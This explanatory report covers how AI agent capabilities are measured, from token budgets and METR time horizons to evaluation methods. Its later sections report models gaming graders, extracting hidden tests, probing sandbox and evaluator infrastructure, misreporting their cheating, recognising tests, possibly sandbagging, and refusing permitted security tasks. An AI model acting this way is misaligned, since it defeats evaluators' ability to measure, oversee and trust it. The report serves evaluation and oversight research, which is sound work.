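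The effect of a larger budget may differ even within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench with BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work. Agents with more money to spend solved more of Cybench but did not do meaningfully better on BOTS.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can spend them on one long run or on ten runs of a million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options at the largest budget for each benchmark, counting a task as solved if any of the runs succeeded:

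| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

(On HealthBench, which has no right or wrong answers, "solved" means scoring above the median of all runs.)

Ten attempts help a lot on an exam question, because each one is a new chance to think of the answer. They help much less when the task requires many dependent steps. If repairing a program takes 8 million tokens, one run of 10 million can finish it, but runs of 1 million will all fail, however many there are. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs did better than one long run once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took at least 23 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget,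 and on FrontierMath three of them (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did better with a single long run.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a 2026 conference paper by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains why the two options differ. Successful runs on any one task tend to use similar numbers of tokens, so the task's success rate is low below a certain budget and climbs quickly around it. This threshold differs from task to task, so the average success rate over a whole benchmark rises smoothly as the budget passes one threshold after another.

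### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

These thresholds depend on how long the task takes a person. AISI compared human times with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed, on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed = a × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here *a* is a constant. If a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens (10^0.7 to 10^1).

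Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens (an invented figure) for a task that takes a person one hour, and the evaluator stops every run at 2.5 million. A ten-minute task needs less than 300,000 tokens, so the cap doesn't affect it. A ten-hour task needs 5 to 10 million, so every run fails, even if the agent would have succeeded with more tokens. The longest task that fits under the cap takes a person between 2.5 and 3.7 hours. Someone who sees only the results can't tell whether the agent failed on longer tasks because of the cap or because it lacked the ability.

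AISI tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. None completed the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

The power law is only a rough guide, because tasks of the same length varied a lot in how many tokens they needed. The exponent may also be biased. Agents succeed less often on long tasks, which leaves fewer successful runs from which to pick the one that used the fewest tokens, and this could make the exponent too high. But tasks that need more tokens than any evaluator allowed are missing from the data, which could make it too low. AISI also gives rounder figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than its exponent implies, since an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

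A larger compute budget will not make models succeed at every long task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs, found that the tokens spent per correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time. But the models' chance of success fell quickly on puzzles that took people longer, and the study concludes that unreliability limited the models more than the compute needed to search for a solution.

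### The effect on trends

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a stated probability. A cap on the compute budget shortens the horizon if it stops the model from finishing the longest tasks. AISI estimated that the best models' horizon for an 80% chance of success on its cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

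That is a sevenfold increase from twenty times the tokens. If the budget had been the agents' only limit, the power law would predict an increase of 20 to 70 times. The larger budget therefore revealed a lot of hidden ability, but the agents soon reached other limits.

The budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at the lower budget, that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper than that would double them about every 2.9 months. (This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.)

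The trend steepened because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of improvement: solving tasks that earlier models could not, solving tasks more consistently, and solving them with fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more consistent on five, but they used fewer tokens on only four. A fixed budget best detects token savings, which were the least widespread improvement.

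AISI's general statement that newer models benefit more from extra compute holds more clearly on some benchmarks than others. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, later models gained more from each tenfold increase in compute on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but release date made little difference on the other three benchmarks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance eventually levelled off in every release period it studied, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any budget.

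A low cap also helps with estimating a horizon, which is only possible if agents fail some of the tasks. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, quotes an AISI post that reported success rates too high to calculate a horizon without the 2.5-million cap. The 14-hour figure probably depends on fewer failures than the 2-hour one, which would make it less certain.

### Would anyone spend that much?

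Some people would probably spend 50 million tokens on a single task, so a score at that budget describes a realistic situation. In the March study, a run with a 50-million-token cap cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's most expensive runs approached $100. A security expert would charge far more for 14 hours of work.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why running an agent can be expensive. The task may be big, in which case a person would also charge more for it, or the agent may be near the limit of its ability and need more and more tokens for each small improvement. Only the second kind of spending looks expensive compared with hiring a person. Benchmarks that compare agents with people have sometimes given the people more resources. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear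 Much Higher* points out that human experts had four times as long as the agents on PaperBench, which asks for replications of research papers. That was reasonable in April 2025, when the best agents stalled after a few hours.

The price of any fixed level of ability also falls sharply over time, according to research that METR cites, although reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Many others may soon be able to afford a result that only a government or a large criminal group could afford this year. Even today's high budgets are realistic for well-funded attackers. Scores at low budgets matter too, because they indicate what people with little money can do now.

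Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example with 20 runs at each budget, spending $1 per run produces one success, at a cost of $20. Spending $5 per run produces ten successes, at $10 each, and spending $10 per run produces twelve, at about $17 each. AISI suggests looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest, which here is $5 per run. But the agent succeeds more often at $10 per run, and the two extra successes cost $50 each, a low price for someone who wants to get into a bank's network. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good estimate of what an ordinary user would spend, but evaluators who want to know the most an agent can do have to test larger budgets.

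The evaluators' own bills are a more serious difficulty. Jorgensen and colleagues describe an evaluation of 107 tasks with five runs each and up to 50 million tokens per run, for a maximum of almost 27 billion tokens per model. At the March average of $10 per run, it would cost about $5,000, which a government institute can afford. Time may be scarcer than money. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that developers release models so quickly that evaluators have less time to test each one. The stopping tool in *Knowing When to Stop* can reduce the number of runs, but it doesn't shorten a long run.

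### Capability curves and minimum informative budgets

AISI's main proposal is to replace the single score with a capability curve, which gives the score at every budget up to the cap. Evaluators don't need separate runs for each point. If they record when each run first succeeded, they can calculate

score at budget t = runs that had succeeded by t tokens / all runs

A curve that is still rising at the cap means that the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues test for this by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

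remaining growth = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

Remaining growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as flat. If an agent scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million, the remaining growth is 6.6 points, so the evaluator stopped too early. By this test, all ten models were still improving on the cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six models run on Terminal-Bench were still improving at 10 million.

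Reading a whole curve from long runs may understate performance at low budgets and so exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget. An agent that expects a week may start differently from one that expects a day, so the first 2.5 million tokens of a long run may not represent what it would do with only 2.5 million. METR recommends telling agents their budget, but says the size of this effect is unclear.

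AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets". Evaluators would raise the budget until the model stops solving new tasks, so that a failure at that point is evidence that the model cannot do the task rather than that the budget was too small. They would have to repeat this for each generation of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving, so a budget chosen for the old models would have been too small for the new ones.

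Readers often can't tell whether a budget was adequate. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for these benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also called for performance curves and for companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-budget use.

Evaluators would need much less compute if they could predict the results of long runs from short ones. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs may therefore be enough to rank models, while a government that wants to know whether a particular attack has become possible still has to do long runs.

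## Does a passing score mean that the agent did the task?

Both passing and failing scores can be wrong. In the example of the shop whose program shows Sunday deliveries, an agent could have read the hidden tests if the evaluators had left a copy in the sandbox. It could then have written code that gives the right date only for the orders in those tests, and passed without fixing the fault. If the evaluators had forgotten to install a package that the program needs, an agent that fully understood the fault might still have failed.

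Scores can be too high because of shortcuts, leaked answers or lax graders, and too low because of bugs, refusals, impossible tasks or deliberate underperformance. *CVE-Bench v2.0* separates two requirements for a benchmark. Agents should not be able to finish a task by a shortcut, and the grader should record a success if and only if the agent completed the task. A benchmark can fail the second requirement even when the agent doesn't cheat. For example, the tests in SWE-bench Verified can miss bugs in an agent's code.

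### What CAISI found in its old transcripts

In December 2025, the US institute, then called CAISI, published the results of a search through transcripts from its past evaluations. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. The model's intentions don't matter under this definition, because misreading a vague rule spoils the measurement as much as breaking a clear one.

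They describe two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it passes the scoring program's checks without doing what the task was meant to require.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code, which contained the repair | 0.1% |
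| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

The averages are low, but the rates differ between models. CAISI searched runs by five models on 498 SWE-bench tasks and found five successful cases of grader gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. That is 0.2% of all runs but 1% of o4-mini's, so its score was one percentage point too high compared with the others. In one case, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it switched off the check instead.

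The rate on CVE-Bench was higher because a few tasks had loopholes that several models found. Each task asks the agent to exploit a particular known vulnerability. In one, the agent was supposed to send a specially formatted request that makes a server hang, but the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding. GPT-4o sent the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding, which doesn't show that the agent could exploit the vulnerability.

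Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench, some models edited the test files, which the scoring system restores before grading.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the search worked. Several language models reviewed each transcript using a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what to count and what to ignore, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating. The models may have missed some cheating, so the rates in the table are lower bounds.

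### Correcting the scores and closing the loopholes

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests two ways to correct scores. If cheating is rare, evaluators can find the affected runs afterwards and discard them. If it is common, they can add a judge model to the scoring system to mark rule-breaking runs as failures. The two methods can give different pass rates because only the second keeps the affected runs in the total.

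CAISI prefers to prevent the problem, so it decided to run its coding evaluations entirely offline and to let agents in cyber evaluations install packages but visit only approved sites. Blocking all internet access there would have been simpler, but agents also used the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation. Evaluators may also underestimate what an agent can do in practice if they forbid something a real attacker would do.

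CAISI also found faults in its own rules. In its old CVE-Bench prompt, it forbade agents to look up more information about the vulnerability, although it thought downloading the software's source code was reasonable. It also didn't tell agents that they had to use the vulnerability to produce the required effect. The new rules allow the download and state that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. When CAISI clarified its prompts, its reviewer models also raised fewer false alarms.

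Another recommendation is that benchmark developers specify what agents may use. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not state a clear preference, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts.

Internet access can change a score considerably. NIST's *Background* cites tests by Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, in which performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's models tried to hack Hugging Face to get a benchmark solution.

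### How often models try to cheat

CAISI's percentages cover cheating that worked, while the UK institute, AISI, measured attempts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action that is out of scope or forbidden by the rules. AISI examined its cyber evaluations, in which agents may hack a target but must stay within set limits. It tested five models, with 475 runs each according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

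| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A language model monitored each run by reading the reasoning and actions and marking any that broke the limits. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used cases that people had identified to estimate how many it missed. These rates are lower bounds as well.

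With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of two or three points even if the runs are independent. So the data don't distinguish the three OpenAI models, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real.

AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks that training methods matter more. But five models from two companies are too few to settle the question. NIST mentions a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases. However, unlike in AISI's results, more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings could be right, because greater skill can only help a model find a shortcut on an impossible task, but can often help it succeed honestly on AISI's tasks.

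The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models mostly cheated by attacking systems other than the target or searching the internet, while Anthropic's more often got around the restrictions of the sandbox. One model was given a task that AISI had misconfigured and made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that the institute introduced after a later incident.

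Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much it reasons before each action, produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Earlier AISI research argued that people may become less able to oversee models over time.

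AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes capability results. As far as AISI knows, undetected cheating has not inflated those results, but this assurance depends on people and monitors detecting each new way of cheating.

### One model, three time horizons

Cheating made it impossible for METR to measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

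The estimate depended on how METR counted those runs:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | (too long for the tasks to measure reliably) |

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an agent attempts a ten-hour task ten times. It succeeds without cheating in three runs, fails without cheating in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators discard those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore shorter than ten hours by the first method, exactly ten hours by the second and longer than ten hours by the third.

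Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly but found a quicker way, while counting it as success overrates a model that cheated because it was stuck. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks most useful for the estimate. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, by the standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. By the most generous method, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied.

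METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat. Clearer rules might therefore have given METR more runs without cheating, although models in AISI's tests sometimes broke rules they had just considered.

### How AISI read 6,390 transcripts

Transcripts can also show that an agent failed for reasons other than a lack of skill. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models made by two developers, which it called A and B. Each model attempted each of 71 private cybersecurity tasks ten times. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025, so their specific faults are dated, but other evaluators can use the same procedure.

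The reviewers began by reading some failed runs from ten tasks. They found that models B4 and B5 sometimes refused to hack. Others eventually stopped trying and asked the user for help, or declared the task impossible. One kept switching between approaches, and another repeated the same actions.

Next, AISI used a program to measure the length and composition of every transcript. About 30% of B4's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages each. In those, 95% of the model's messages were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." B4 typically entered these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 runs. The grader had scored all these runs as ordinary failures, but AISI could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

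The same counts revealed problems with the setup. If a message contained no tool call, the scaffold sent the model a reminder to continue. Three of B's models called a tool in less than 75% of their messages, so they used part of their budget on these reminders. A's reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set it to "high".

Finally, the reviewers used keywords and a language model to search for particular behaviour. A warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. The reviewers also compared message length with tool use on ten tasks that no model solved, and found that some models wrote longer messages as they stopped working. One resignation letter from A1 began, "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration".

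AISI ran the language-model search on only some of the transcripts and did not check its accuracy. It also did not test how many failures would disappear with a better prompt or scaffold. The review therefore showed that some scores were too low, but not by how much.

Examining why runs failed can change how two models compare. *Terminal-Bench*'s leaderboard placed GPT-5.1 Codex 6.5 points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. In *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), Transluce, a nonprofit that develops the transcript-analysis tool Docent, reports a gap of 11.4 points in its own runs. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%. The prompt never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was 7 points ahead. This suggests that timeouts are a likely cause of the gap, but it doesn't establish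 which model is better, because the comparison leaves out the slow tasks, on which the newer model may have been worse.

### Inspect Scout and Transect

AISI and Meridian Labs later built Inspect Scout, a free tool that can search thousands of transcripts at once. It uses scanners, which are programs that look for one kind of event and record the result. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* mentions ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is in a test, and for attempts to use a command that isn't available. CAISI helped design some of the tool's features, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

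In the recommended procedure, evaluators start with a question and a well-organised set of transcripts. They read a sample, narrow the question to something they can detect, build a scanner, and check it against human judgement before using its results. When Dubois and colleagues suspected that refusals had lowered their Cybench scores, they first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search missed many refusals because models word them differently.

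The researchers then had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories: no refusal, some refusal but real progress, avoidance of the task without an open refusal, and persistent refusal with no attempt. The language model had to read each transcript in full because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, it sometimes carried on with the hacking task in the transcript instead of classifying the transcript, so the researchers made its instructions more explicit.

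Checking a scanner is especially important when the behaviour it looks for is rare. As an invented example, suppose that agents cheat in 10 of 1,000 runs, and that a scanner catches 90% of the cheating but wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. It will flag 9 cheating runs and about 20 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the runs it flags will be honest. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading some transcripts that the scanner did not flag, since those are the only place to find cases it missed. Evaluators need to check a scanner again whenever they change the model behind it.

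The same methods can expose a faulty benchmark. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) suggests looking for agents that reach the answer key or try to pass by listing every possible answer.

A run that fills hundreds of pages and involves several agents is hard to follow, even with scanners. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for following such runs, which AISI released in October 2026. The tool is built on Scout and shows the agent's activities, token use, delegated work, and events such as errors on one timeline. A reviewer can go from any label on the timeline to the passage it is based on. Evaluators define the possible labels in a file that they can reuse for similar evaluations, which lets others repeat and audit the analysis.

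The researchers tried the tool on an evaluation of AI research that had produced almost 13 million tokens. The agents had spent their effort mainly on operational work and on writing the paper, with little sign that they had spent a sustained period developing hypotheses. A grade for the finished paper would not have shown this. But the finding comes from only one run, and *Transect* (2026) cautions that the tool cannot make up for too few observations.

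### Answers learned in training

Some inflated scores can't be detected from the transcript. If a benchmark's solutions were in the model's training data, the agent may reproduce a fix from memory, which looks just like competent work. CAISI distinguishes this from solution contamination, in which the agent finds the answer during the run. Cutting off internet access prevents only solution contamination, and only if the sandbox contains no answers. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file.

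New or private tasks are the main protection against memorised answers. AISI's 71 tasks were private, and CAISI's version of CVE-Bench includes private ones. A task can still leak later, and sharing material about it makes this more likely. CAISI wants evaluators to share transcripts so that others can look for cheating, and it wants benchmark developers to supply solutions that reviewer models can read. Both could end up in the training data of future models. CAISI's compromise is to publish transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and perhaps to share solutions only on request.

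### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. METR saw it in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reasoned about the evaluation environment. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside an AISI sandbox. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of AISI's recent research activity.

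The clue can be very small. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed this only after AgentHarm was released.

Recognising a test does not by itself change a capability score, because a model that knows it is being tested may still do its best. It matters more for conclusions about behaviour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model recognises 60% of its tests and mistakes the rest for real work. If it breaks the rules in 1% of the tests it recognises and 10% of the others, the evaluators would observe a rate of 4.6%, less than half the 10% that users would experience. The observed rate could also be too high, if a model breaks the rules more often in tests because it believes that nothing there is real.

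Evaluators can compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. This comparison is weak because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the tests it recognises may differ from the others in ways that affect its behaviour.

Good behaviour in a test therefore becomes harder to interpret as models improve. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. METR might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since the model could have learned to hide it.

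A model that recognises a test might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its transcript could look like that of a model that lacks the skill. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for models that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones, as a warning sign. AISI has tested ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which investigators try to tell which models are hiding something. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, has urged NIST to support work on evaluation awareness in agents. A government cannot rule out a dangerous ability just by adding runs or raising the token budget, because a model that fails on purpose can fail those runs too.

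## How is the progress of agents measured over time?

It is hard to measure progress with the same benchmark for years because benchmarks become saturated. Once the best agents pass nearly every task, a better agent can barely score higher. Evaluators then write harder tasks, but they can't run them on older models that developers have withdrawn. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, when the nonprofit enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer available, and the oldest, such as GPT-3, would have needed a heavily modified scaffold. Because the tests change, agents that scored 60% in 2023 and in 2026 may have very different abilities.

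Evaluators can put such results on one scale in two main ways. They can link benchmarks statistically, using models tested on more than one of them, or they can rate every task by how long it takes a skilled person.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind uses the same idea as the statistical model that NIST recommends, in which the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. Suppose three models have taken two benchmarks, with these invented results:

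| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | not tested | 88% |

The log-odds of a 50% score are 0 and those of an 88% score are about 2, so B is about 2 units above A, and C is about 2 units above B. C is therefore about 4 units above A, although the two never took the same test. C would have scored about 98% on the old benchmark, only 10 points more than B, because that benchmark was nearly saturated. On the new benchmark, B and C are 38 points apart.

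The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B memorised some of the old benchmark's answers, its score there would be too high, and the index would overstate C's lead over A. Using many models and benchmarks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

A single number also hides differences between subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports an overall index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A different mix of benchmarks could have reversed the overall order. The units have no meaning outside the index, so a rise from 162 to 166 shows that a model has improved, but not what it can now do.

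### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR introduced its time horizon in March 2025 in an attempt to measure ability in a unit that people understand. It uses tasks from RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems), HCAST (a larger set covering software, machine learning and cybersecurity), and a group of short software tasks that METR wrote for the purpose. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

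METR pays people to do the same tasks as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

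METR then chooses a scaffold for the agent on a small set of practice tasks and runs it six times on each task in the main set. The longer a task takes people, the less often agents succeed at it. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve. If *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* the human time and *h* the agent's 50% horizon, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log2 h − log2 t)

Every doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, *b*. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so

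80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.39 / b)

On this curve, a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a *b* of 0.6 would have a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, *h* and *b*, so it can't fit the easy and the hard tasks separately. Suppose a new version of the agent does better on very long tasks and the same on everything else. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter, say with a horizon of 5 hours and a *b* of 0.4, and the 80% horizon drops from 48 minutes to 27. METR (2026) acknowledges this flaw and says a more flexible curve would be better. It kept the simple curve partly because the 80% figure began as a check on the 50% one, and partly so that readers could follow the method.

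To estimate the speed of progress, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line through the models that were the best of their time. The slope of the line is the number of doublings per year, and

doubling time in months = 12 / doublings per year

A straight line on this chart means exponential growth. A slope of 1.7 gives a doubling time of seven months, and a slope of 3.3 gives 3.6 months. METR also tested a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which speeds up without limit. The exponential curve fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than either.

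### What a time horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go, while a person would build it up in stages.

The 50% success rate that defines an agent's horizon is an average across tasks, and the agent's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. The horizon is therefore less informative about a particular two-hour task than the 50% figure suggests.

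The people METR timed had never seen the code before, and they worked more slowly than someone who knew it. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced team member might need far less time, and would also know things that no written task contains.

The steps of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them among themselves. METR considers debugging a complicated system a long task when each repair exposes a new fault.

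Finally, the horizon applies only to the kinds of task in the set. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

### From the first version to Time Horizon 1.1

METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of around an hour.

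For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, the free testing framework that UK AISI developed. The models had not changed, but their horizons did:

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
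| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

In METR's version 1.1, the estimated horizons of most older models fell and those of the newer ones rose, which made the trend line steeper. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the earliest GPT-4 in the first version and 91 times in version 1.1. This raised the number of doublings between the two models' release dates from 5.7 to 6.5.

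| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not re-test the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.)

A doubling time of 109 days means growth of about tenfold a year, and one of 89 days means about seventeenfold, so the change in the last row is larger than it looks. The choice of starting year matters even more than the choice of tasks.

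METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The change of software had little effect. When METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, the horizons were almost the same, although GPT-4o and o3 had done somewhat better in the old system on the old tasks. The new doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes how much the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks in version 1.1 were also in the first version, so a result inside the interval is less reassuring than it would be if all the tasks were new.

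### The harder tasks of November 2026

By 2026 version 1.1 was also close to saturation, and on 20 November METR published results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on those new tasks whose answers a program can check. This is about two-thirds of a working week, though some press reports called it a full one.

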